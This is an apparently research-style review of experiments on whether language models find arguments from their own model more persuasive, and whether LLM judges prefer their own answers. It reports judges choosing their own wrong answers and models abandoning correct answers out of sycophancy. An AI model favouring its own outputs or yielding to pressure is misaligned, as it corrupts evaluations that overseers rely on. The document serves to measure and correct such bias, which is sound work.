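# Measuring whether same-model authorship makes arguments more persuasive to a language model

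## What it means for a model to find its own arguments more persuasive

Much of what large language models (LLMs) now read comes from other models. Developers use LLMs as judges that score other systems' outputs, and as agents that pass plans, reviews and objections to one another. The writer and reader are often copies of the same model running in separate sessions, and the reader may give a text more weight because its own model wrote it. Most research on this possibility concerns self-preference, the tendency of a judge to rate its own output above others' by more than quality warrants. Persuasion instead means that a model changes its answer after reading an argument.

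Suppose a model has to decide an appeal between a landlord and a tenant. It reads the facts and answers that the tenant should win. It then reads an argument for the landlord, and the experimenter asks it to decide again. The argument may come from another session of the same model, from a different company's model, or from a human lawyer. If the model switches to the landlord's side more often when the argument came from the same model, and the arguments are otherwise equally good, then authorship has affected its decisions.

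Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test. They chose 15 real cases on which appeal judges had split, because a split shows that competent lawyers disagree. Five cases came from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland. Twenty model configurations decided each case from the facts and the central legal question alone, then read an argument for the opposite side. Every argument in this trial came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model whose arguments had won most often in their earlier trials.

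GPT-5.1 was also among the readers, so the trial includes an unplanned case of same-model authorship. It changed its answer in 17% of trials at medium reasoning effort and 19% at low. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% or 18%, depending on how much it could reason first, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7% or 11%. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly more often than the other large closed models, but this is not evidence of an own-model effect. Readers differ in how easily they change any answer (the small Qwen3-8B changed in 72% to 81% of trials), and none of them took the same one-sided test with a different writer. Testing for the effect would require comparing how often GPT-5.1 changes its answer in response to its own arguments and to those of other writers.

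### The same-model advantage

Call the model that writes the argument the persuader and the model whose answer it is meant to change the target. Belief shift is the change in the target's stated answer, probability or agreement after it reads the argument. "Belief" here means no more than what the target states when someone asks. For a target *T*, a question *q* and an argument *a* in favour of a claim *c*:

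$$\Delta_T(a) = P_T(c \mid q, a) - P_T(c \mid q)$$

where *P* is the probability that the target gives to the claim, with or without the argument in front of it. The same-model advantage is the difference between two such shifts, averaged over many questions:

$$\text{Advantage}_T = \overline{\Delta}_T(a_{\text{same}}) - \overline{\Delta}_T(a_{\text{other}})$$

The definition has a condition attached: the two arguments must support the same claim and must not differ in quality, length or format.

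In an invented example, the target initially gives the landlord a 30% chance of being in the right. Its estimate rises to 48% if it reads an argument from its own model, 42% if the argument is from another model, and 40% if it is from a human. These are shifts of 18, 12 and 10 percentage points (pp), so the same-model advantage is 6 pp over the other model and 8 pp over the human. Both figures are worth reporting because the other model also has a 2 pp advantage over the human, and that part of the 8 pp cannot come from the target's own model having written the text.

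The starting probability cancels when one shift is subtracted from the other (48 minus 42 gives the same 6). An experimenter still needs it to know whether either argument moved the target at all and how much room the target had to move. Models also change their answers without any argument. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta gave nine models 14 judging tasks and checked whether their verdicts changed after prompt changes that carry no information, such as repeating the question or adding a random string of characters. On average, between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. An LLM that tried to persuade the models over ten turns overturned 62% to 91% of verdicts, depending on the task, which leaves little room for one author to be more persuasive than another.

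Small samples also make a difference between authors harder to interpret. Suppose a target ended up agreeing with one author on 48% of 100 questions and with the other on 42%. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the standard error of that 6-percentage-point difference is about 7 percentage points.

### Who wrote the text, who is said to have written it, and where it stands

"The model's own argument" can mean three things. The actual source of a text is whoever wrote it. The attributed source is whoever the prompt names as the writer, truthfully or not. Authorship in context depends on whether the text appears in a user turn or a model turn of the conversation. Text in a model turn appears as something the model wrote earlier, but an experimenter can put any text there, including text written by a human.

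Actual source, attributed source and authorship in context each need a separate test. To test the actual source, the experimenter opens a fresh session, gives no label, and changes only who wrote the argument. To test the attributed source, the experimenter keeps the text word for word and changes the label, which is called an attribution swap. To test authorship in context, the experimenter moves an identical text from the user's turn to the model's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied all three while models rated code and other actions. They found that ratings became more lenient mainly when the action appeared in the model's own turn, while stating who the author was made little difference.

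Seeing its own first answer can affect how a model responds in a persuasion test, even when the argument arrives in the user's turn. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city, on 2,000 questions. A second prompt then reported the answer of "another LLM" with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final choice. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. The model changed its mind in 13.1% of trials when it could see the answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%.

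Simple copying does not explain this. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers inserted a wrong answer as the model's own, and the model abandoned it in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. The experiment measured belief shifts, as changes in both answers and confidence, but it involved no arguments. The advising LLM was also fictional, and the prompt always described it as trained on the same dataset as the target model, so the results cannot show whether similarity between the adviser and the target matters.

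Seeing its first answer can make a model either more or less likely to change it. Suttle and Lillis repeated their one-sided trial with the model's original decision left in the conversation. GPT-5.1 at low effort then changed its answer in 6% of trials instead of 19%, as Kumaran and colleagues' result would suggest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the smaller reasoning budget, the rate rose from 18% to 66%, and it rose by 31 to 59 percentage points across all four Claude configurations. Suttle and Lillis attribute this rise to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking. Whatever the cause, an experiment that shows the first answer with one author's arguments but hides it with another's will mostly measure the effect of showing that answer.

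### Preferring a text and being persuaded by it

A judge can prefer one of two essays without changing its own view of the question. A target can also change its answer because of one relevant fact in a clumsy paragraph that any judge would mark down. The early self-preference experiments, described in the next section, had judges score texts or choose between them, a task that does not require the judge to have an opinion or change it.

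Suttle and Lillis show directly that two measures of persuadability can give different results on the same material. In their main trial, a judge read opposing arguments by two different models and decided the case, and they measured how much the identity of the better advocate swayed the result. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, with reasoning at its minimum, was the least persuadable of all 20 configurations by this measure. But when it read only one argument, against its own earlier decision, it changed its answer in 82% of trials, which puts it among the most persuadable.

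The question the model is asked also matters. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From an existing corpus of these threads, they took 2,262 posts and formed 3,016 pairs, each with one reply that had earned a delta and one reply to the same post that had not. They kept only direct replies to the post, so that each label reflects a single argument rather than a long exchange.

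Eight models read the replies one at a time: GPT-5.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In the first-person version, the model played the poster and reported whether the reply had changed its view. In the third-person version, the model was an outside observer and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

All eight models accepted fewer arguments as observers than as posters. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed the most. As the poster, it wrongly accepted a failed reply in 37.6% of all judgements and wrongly rejected a successful one in 8.0%. When it was the observer, these rates were 8.6% and 38.2%. Half of the replies had succeeded, so it accepted about 80% of replies as the poster and about 20% as the observer. GLM-4.7, which already rejected most replies as the poster, gave the same verdict in both roles 90% of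 the time. On average across the models, acceptance fell by 23.5 to 26.0 percentage points for replies that used logical argument and by 13.9 to 19.7 points for replies that did not.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster tends to give in because the argument is addressed to it in the user's turn, and that this pressure goes away when it judges a third party. That is plausible, but predicting what a stranger did also brings in assumptions about how often people on such forums change their minds, and a model that assumes they rarely do will answer no. Neither prompt captures a view the model held beforehand. The first-person prompt assigns it an opinion and asks whether a character with that opinion has moved, which is closer to belief shift than the observer's prediction but is still a simulation. The forum replies also provide no comparison between same-model and other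 authors. Still, changing the perspective while keeping every argument the same moved acceptance by far more than the 6 pp in the invented example, so a test of authorship has to ask the same question from the same perspective for every author.

### What else could produce the gap

If a target moves further after arguments from its own model, the simplest rival explanation is that those arguments were better. In Suttle and Lillis's main trial, four models wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won 58% to about 70% of the time on average, and 63% to over 90% of the time in that judge's most lopsided pairing. GPT-5.1 would probably show a large own-model gap if it read its own arguments alongside those of the older GPT-4o, but judges from other companies also ranked GPT-4o's arguments last.

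A third model that wrote neither text can serve as a comparison. If it moved 17 pp after the first text in the invented example and 11 pp after the second, it would show the same 6 pp gap, and none of that gap could be attributed to authorship.

The more usual remedy is an oracle label, an outside verdict on which text is better, from an answer key, a program, people or uninvolved models. On contested questions such verdicts are weak. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the legal arguments and agreed on only 100, and neither placed GPT-4o last. In the forum data, the models' first-person verdicts matched the posters' only slightly better than chance, with error rates of 41.1% to 46.1% where guessing would give 50%. A model may therefore not find two texts equally good even when people do. One author's texts also vary in quality. When Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against itself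 and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case, that side won more often in all eight comparisons, though mostly by small margins.

Shared knowledge is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model's argument rests on facts and assumptions that another copy of the model shares, so the copy treats the premises as plausible. A different model may cite something that is unfamiliar to the target or that the target treats as false. Shared errors have the same effect, moving the target towards a mistake it was already disposed to make. A person with the same beliefs would be equally persuasive, so the effect comes more from shared content than from authorship, and rewording the text will not remove it.

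Models in general may have such common ground. Chen and colleagues found that their eight models mostly agreed with one another more than with people. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, pairs of models scored from 0.190 to 0.548, while agreement between a model and the human posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The lowest score between two models was barely above the highest between a model and the posters, so the common ground is uneven, but it is still a reason to compare a target's own model with other models as well as with people.

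The effects of length and formatting can be mistaken for an effect of authorship because models have consistent habits in both. In the forum data, longer replies were the most persuasive, with an odds ratio of 1.36 for the models and 1.46 for the humans (a ratio above 1 means the feature raises the odds of a changed mind). Links to outside sources also made replies more persuasive to both. Bullet points and numbered lists had a small positive effect that was statistically reliable only for the models. Models also favoured replies that kept close to the vocabulary of the original post, whereas people favoured replies that brought in something new. A model may consistently pick up the phrasing of a question when it writes, and if so, its arguments would have this advantage with any model that reads them.

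The order of the arguments matters whenever a target or judge sees two together. Suttle and Lillis reran their GPT-4o against GPT-5.1 trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge, and eight of the 20 configurations significantly favoured either the first or the second side. If the same-model argument always comes second, a bias towards the second position will look like a preference for same-model arguments.

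All of these can create a gap where authorship has no effect. A judge that cannot tell good arguments from bad can instead hide a real gap. GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning is at the top of that 11% to 58% range, and 58% is roughly what a coin toss would give. Suttle and Lillis interpret its near-indifference between strong and weak advocates in the main trial as a failure to tell the arguments apart, not as independence of mind. A same-model advantage of zero means little unless the same target also responds to quality differences that the experimenter has planted.

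No single manipulation addresses every rival explanation. Researchers most often use the five below, and each leaves some open that another can address.

| Manipulation | What the experimenter does | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Pairs same-model texts with other authors' texts that support the same claim and score alike on quality | Claim, measured quality, often length | Errors in the quality scores; style; premises the target already shares |
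| Paraphrase | Rewords each text to hide its author | Claim and main content | Quality lost or gained in rewording; the paraphraser's own style; shared premises |
| Style transfer | Rewrites a text in the manner of a chosen author | Content, as far as the rewriting is faithful | Whether the imitation works; traces of the rewriter; differences in quality between styles |
| Attribution swap | Shows one text under different author labels, some of them false | Every word of the text | Any effect of the actual source; whether the reader accepts the label |
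| Full crossing | Has every persuader argue to every target | Each persuader's general strength and each target's general readiness to change, once averaged out | Why a model does better with itself: style, recognition, or shared knowledge and errors |

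## Choosing between its own answer and another model's

The simplest way to look for an effect of authorship is to show a judge model two answers to the same question, one written by the same model and one by another, and ask which is better. These experiments measure which answer the judge prefers, not how much its beliefs shift. Their results are hard to interpret because a judge may choose its own answer when that answer is better, or when it cannot tell the two apart and has to pick one.

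### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, ran an early experiment that later teams have repeated and tried to correct. They took 2,000 news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, each with a human-written summary. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-chat summarized every article, using one sentence for XSUM and three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail.

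Each model then judged two unlabelled summaries of an article, one of them its own, with the article in view. It answered "1" or "2" to one of two questions. "Which summary do you prefer?" gave a self-preference score, and "Which summary did you write?" gave a self-recognition score. Each score is the probability that the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means that it favoured neither summary. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the score over both orders of presentation, because GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

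GPT-4 scored 0.705 for self-preference and 0.672 for recognition on XSUM, and 0.912 and 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail. The two weaker models stayed close to 0.5 on most measures. In a second version, the models saw one summary at a time and labeled it as their own or not. GPT-4 almost always labeled summaries as not its own, even those it had written.

To see whether GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was deserved, the researchers had 20 people compare summaries from the three models. The annotators preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries more strongly than the annotators did, so quality alone did not seem to explain the preference.

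The researchers then tried to show that recognition causes preference. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples, to recognize their own summaries. Training on 500 XSUM articles raised GPT-3.5's recognition score on that dataset from 0.535 to 0.896 and its self-preference score from 0.582 to 0.898. Training on CNN/DailyMail raised recognition on that dataset from 0.481 to 0.959 and self-preference from 0.431 to 0.970, and part of the gain carried over to XSUM. Across all the trained models, the relationship between the two scores was close to linear.

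The control runs make that line harder to interpret. Panickssery and colleagues also trained the models on tasks that had nothing to do with authorship, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning had not introduced a confound. But fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on CNN/DailyMail to choose the longer summary lowered its recognition score on that dataset to 0.169 and its preference score to 0.188. A simpler explanation is that the model learned one rule for choosing between two summaries and applied it both when asked which summary it wrote and when asked which it preferred. A model trained to spot its own summaries could do the same, and its two scores would then rise together without recognition causing preference.

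Panickssery and colleagues tested the reverse explanation, that training had improved the summaries and the judges were responding to quality. The judges slightly disfavored the fine-tuned models' new summaries (an average preference of 0.46), which counts against this explanation. The researchers also acknowledged that a correlation cannot prove their hypothesis, and that measuring self-preference properly requires an independent judgment of quality.

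Later work has also questioned whether models recognize their own text at all. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models with questions the models had devised to identify their own answers, and found no general or consistent self-recognition. The models seemed to choose whichever answer looked best regardless of its origin, and they largely agreed on which models wrote the best answers. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten candidates wrote a text did about as well as chance. Length may account for some of the earlier successes. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that when texts had the same length, this small model mostly could not tell its own from other models', although it could still tell its own from human writing.

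### Answers with a key

People can disagree about which of two summaries is better, so it is hard to say that a judge is wrong to prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the ChangeMyView study, used tasks with right and wrong answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). The oracle label, which marks an answer as right or wrong, came from an answer key or from running the code.

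Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families served as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie. It saw every pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflicted, the researchers recorded a tie.

They then looked only at questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. They counted the judge's preference for its own answer as legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was incorrect. The harmful rate is the share of cases in which the judge chose its own answer, out of all the cases in which its answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

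The two measures gave different results for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, on MATH500. It chose its own answer in 55.2% of all its comparisons. Where only one answer was right, 97.3% of its votes for itself were correct. But on the few problems that it got wrong and the other model got right, it still chose its own answer 86.2% of the time. This harmful rate was 73.5% on MMLU and 62.7% on the programming tasks. Across the eleven judges, the models that were better at a task tended to have higher harmful rates on it, although the link was weak for programming.

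The harmful rate also depended heavily on the other model. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time when the correct answer came from Llama-3.2-1B, but only 20.7% of the time when it came from GPT-4o. A fixed preference for its own text should not vary this much, so the way the correct answer is written, or the mix of questions the other model got right, must also matter.

Letting the judge reason in writing before its verdict reduced the harmful rate, from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. The reductions on MMLU were generally smaller, such as from 48.1% to 41.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

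Oracle labels separate deserved votes from undeserved ones, but they do not show why the undeserved votes occur. A model that answered a question wrongly may repeat its mistake or guess when it judges two answers to that question, because the question is hard for it. Either would produce votes for its own wrong answer, and so a high harmful rate, even if authorship played no part.

### Splitting the bias in two

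Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the problem as a formula. It has three ingredients:

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the oracle label favours the judge's own answer. Despite its name, it is a win rate against the other model.
- LSP, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer when that answer is better.
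- ILSP, illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer when that answer is worse.

The judge's overall probability of voting for itself is Acc · LSP + (1 − Acc) · ILSP. An unbiased judge's would equal Acc, so the bias is the difference between the two:

$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP} - \text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})$$

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly rejects it. Suppose that a judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons (Acc = 0.6), and that the judge has a 40% chance of picking its own answer when it is worse (ILSP = 0.4) and an 85% chance when it is better (LSP = 0.85). The first term is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, so the bias is 0.07. The judge votes for itself 67% of the time, 7 pp more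 often than its answer is better.

A judge that picks answers at random, regardless of who wrote them, can also look biased on this formula. Its ILSP and LSP are both 0.5, so if its own answers are better only 30% of the time, its bias is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20, which looks like strong self-preference. If its answers are better 60% of the time, the bias is −0.10, which looks like a preference for the other model's answers. Roytburg and colleagues focus on ILSP because undeserved votes are the harmful ones, but a random judge still has an ILSP of 0.5. Interpreting a judge's ILSP requires knowing how often it would vote for a wrong answer that it did not write.

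### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with someone else's

Roytburg and colleagues measure exactly that, with a control they call the evaluator quality baseline. For each judge it works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model, according to the oracle label.
2. Ask the judge to choose between its own answer and the reference, in both orders, and record the average probability that it gives to its own.
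3. Find a third model, the proxy, whose answer to the same question also lost to the same reference.
4. Ask the same judge to choose between the proxy's answer and the reference, and record the probability that it gives to the proxy's. If several proxies qualify, average them.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The excess is the average of these differences over all such questions. It measures the part of the judge's vote for its own wrong answers that depends on the judge having written them. A paired *t*-test then checks whether the excess is reliably above zero.

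Subtracting one vote from the other removes the judge's uncertainty, which is present in both. The judge, the question and the correct answer are the same each time, and both wrong answers lost to the correct one. If the judge cannot solve the problem and gives its own wrong answer a 55% chance, it will probably give another model's wrong answer about 50%, and only the remaining 5 percentage points can come from authorship. The same-model advantage in persuasion is calculated the same way, using belief shifts instead of votes.

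To check that uncertainty was similar in both votes, Roytburg and colleagues compared how evenly each judge divided its probability between the two options when its own answer was in the pair and when the proxy's was. The splits were usually about equally even, with a correlation of 0.85.

They applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen, Wei and colleagues, covering nine datasets, 16 models and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only about 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the main results table, 28 still show a statistically significant excess and 21 show an excess of zero or less. The table below shows a selection. The control vote is the difference between the two columns on either side of it, and N is the number of wrong or inferior answers used in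 the estimate.

| Judge | Dataset | Vote for own worse answer | Control vote | Excess | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 pp | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 pp | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 pp | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 pp | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 pp | 873 |
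| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 pp | 2,038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 pp | 324 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 pp | 104 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | XSUM | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 pp | 173 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two of the models on which Panickssery and colleagues based their claim, have large negative values. On this measure, GPT-4 judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than other models', giving its own a 47.2% chance on XSUM and the others about 70%. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, which held for both models on CNN/DailyMail.

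The 10% figure is an average and can hide large effects in individual models, so a model's own result is a better guide to that model. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B kept over a third of its original 54.1% self-preference, although the mean reduction across the eleven judges is 98.8%. Seven of the judges (five, according to the study's text) have an excess below zero, and each contributes a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets Qwen2.5-72B's smaller reduction in the mean.

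### What survives the control

Self-preference remains clearest in larger models. On MMLU, the excess grows with model size across the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 pp for the 3B model (3 billion parameters) through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 pp to 19.3 pp for the 72B model. Seven of the eleven judges have a significant excess on MMLU, compared with two of eleven on MATH500. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that post-training may lead a model to prefer certain ways of arguing a point, which would affect even multiple-choice questions because the judge sees an explanation along with the chosen letter.

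These MMLU estimates for large models come from few cases, because good models give few wrong answers to test them on. There were 50 for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, 58 for Llama-3.3-70B and only 20 for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. The excesses are still significant, but their size is uncertain. Qwen2.5-72B's excess on MMLU ranged from 9.5 to 33.6 pp depending on which model supplied the reference answer.

AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions that models answer in free text, provides many more cases, with at least 873 inferior answers behind each estimate. The excess is slightly negative for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, then rises to 4.9 pp at 7B, 9.2 pp at 14B and 11.9 pp at 32B. In separate tests of three models on translation and truthfulness, all six results were significantly positive, between 3.1 and 12.3 pp.

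With the control in place, written reasoning helps less reliably than Chen, Wei and colleagues found. On MATH500, the excess rose with reasoning from 9.4 to 18.9 pp for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 pp for Qwen2.5-14B. On MMLU, it fell for all five models that took both versions. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of results rest on very different numbers of wrong answers.

### Are the proxies, the labels and the models good enough?

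The control assumes that the proxy's wrong answer is about as good as the judge's, but the oracle label shows only that both lost to the same reference. If the proxy's answer was the better of the two, the measured excess is too low. This might explain part of GPT-4's negative result, since its proxies included Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, both newer than GPT-4. It is a less obvious explanation for GPT-3.5, whose proxies were small Llama and Hermes models.

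For large judges, the error may go in the opposite direction and inflate the excess, because most of the available proxies are weaker than Qwen2.5-72B and a weaker model's wrong answer may be less convincing. Roytburg and colleagues also ran the analysis using only the two proxies whose overall accuracy was closest to the judge's. Averaged over the three tasks with an answer key, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 pp for Qwen2.5-72B, from 11.6 to 3.9 pp for Qwen2.5-32B and from 4.4 to 2.1 pp for Llama-3.3-70B. With standard errors of 3 to 4 pp, only the 72B model's excess is still clearly above zero. Roytburg and colleagues consider the alternative strategies consistent with their main one, which is fair for most of the judges, but some of the large judges' excess probably comes from the quality of the proxies.

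A proxy may also come from the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge favours other Qwen models as well as itself, counting those models as "other" would make the excess look too small. Roytburg and colleagues removed same-family proxies and found little change.

The oracle labels for open-ended tasks come from models. On AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, the label is a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Pairs of these models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, which is good agreement, but they still differed on many answers. For the news summaries, the label came from GPT-5. Random label errors should affect the judge's answer and the proxy's about equally and largely cancel, but errors tied to one model's style would not. If the three oracle models undervalue the way Gemma writes, they will label its answers inferior when they are not, and Gemma's votes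 for those answers will look like self-preference. This makes the AlpacaEval estimates weaker evidence than their sample sizes suggest.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controls for quality by comparing answers with similar scores. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 models to 100 questions, and kept only pairs of answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. They then compared how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair with a baseline built from pairs that excluded its answers. To rule out judges that choose at random, before measuring bias they required each judge to pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the gap in quality was large.

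The study found that more capable models were not less biased, and that several of the best ones showed pronounced self-preference. Its matching of answers by quality is the weak point, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the largest gap at which two answers counted as equal. Three human experts, judging cases chosen to be difficult, agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time.

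The models in these experiments are also old, which matters most for the study by Roytburg and colleagues. Its judges include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Qwen2.5 series, and its newest is Llama 4 Scout. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight models each answered 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written which. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model doesn't score higher simply because it writes better answers.

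All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Random ranking would move weak models' answers up towards the middle and strong models' answers down, so it cannot easily explain why the strong models also favoured themselves. In simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the gap was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

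This shows that newer models still rank their own answers higher than outsiders do, but Ansari and colleagues had no answer key and no equivalent of the control with wrong answers. Shared knowledge could therefore explain the gap, since a model that would recommend a certain drug will probably rank any answer recommending it highly. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten newer judges and found that an apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for confounds.

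### From choosing a wrong answer to being talked into one

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may have already held that view before reading either answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues had the models write their answers with no randomness, so a fresh copy of the same model would probably make the same mistake if it had to answer the question. In that case, its vote shows that another model's correct answer failed to change its mind. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* argued that a model evaluates an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and comparing the results, and that two copies of one model are more likely to agree.

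Being argued into a wrong answer is different because the target starts with the right answer, or with none, and adopts a wrong one after reading an argument from a copy of itself that got the question wrong. The risk seems highest on questions that a model answers correctly in some sessions and incorrectly in others. The harmful rate includes these questions only when the model's one recorded answer was wrong, and it combines them with questions the model always gets wrong, where it has no correct belief to lose.

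In the control results on MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave other models' wrong answers a 42.7% chance against a correct one, and 19.3 percentage points more when the wrong answer was its own. If persuasion worked the same way, most of the damage would come from plausible arguments on subjects the target does not know well, whoever wrote them, and same-model authorship would add to it. These percentages should not carry over, because the judge had the correct answer in front of it each time. A target that reads a single argument has nothing to compare it with, and in Suttle and Lillis's trials GPT-5-nano was far easier to sway when it read only one.

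One version of the control used by Roytburg and colleagues helps separate a model's preference for its own conclusion from a preference for its own reasoning. It used only proxies that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so the two texts differed in their reasoning but not in their conclusion. Averaged over the three tasks with an answer key, the excess was 13.5 pp for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 pp for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 pp for Qwen2.5-72B. For the other eight judges it was zero or negative. Since both texts reached the same conclusion, the excess in those three models must come from how their own model argued for it, whether through wording, intermediate facts or the order of the steps.

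A persuasion test could use the same pairs of texts. The experimenter would choose questions that the target model had just answered correctly, then show it an argument for a wrong answer, written either by the same model or by a different one. Both arguments in a pair would support the same wrong answer. The experimenter would count how often the target gave up its correct answer after reading each kind of argument.

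## Paraphrasing the text to remove signs of who wrote it

Three large judges preferred their own reasoning to another model's, even when both supported the same wrong answer. Rewording the text is one way to test whether the wording caused this. The preference should disappear if a judge favours an answer because it recognizes its own phrasing, but survive if the judge shares the beliefs or reasoning in the answer, since the reworded version makes the same claims.

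Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing two words with synonyms made judges somewhat less likely to choose their own wrong answers, but paraphrasing a whole answer made them more likely to. The study measured which of two answers a judge preferred, not belief shift.

### The reading test

Mahbub and Feng used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that average around 4,200 words. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 answered 2,086 questions, each picking one of four options and giving a short reason.

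The same models then acted as judges. A judge read the passage, the question and two unlabelled answers, and picked one answer as correct. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped its verdict if the order changed the verdict. They also dropped pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong.

The paper reports harmful self-preference as the judge's accuracy on questions that it had itself answered wrongly and the other model had answered correctly. An accuracy of 27% on these questions means that the judge chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time.

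The stronger models overrated themselves, and the weaker ones underrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts gave it a 73% win rate against the other models, when its true win rate was 66%. In a separate session, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which answer it had written, and on the harmful cases its replies correlated with its preferences (r = 0.63). They take this as evidence that recognition drives preference. But as with Panickssery and colleagues' scores, a judge that applied one rule to both questions would produce the same correlation.

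### Changing two words

To disguise a judge's answer, Mahbub and Feng had Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, replace two words in it with synonyms. It avoided words that appeared in the question. Recognition fell, most of all for the stronger models, and accuracy on the harmful cases rose. They repeated the test with four more judges and give exact figures for these:

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong, before | After | Recognition of its own answers, before | After |
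|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
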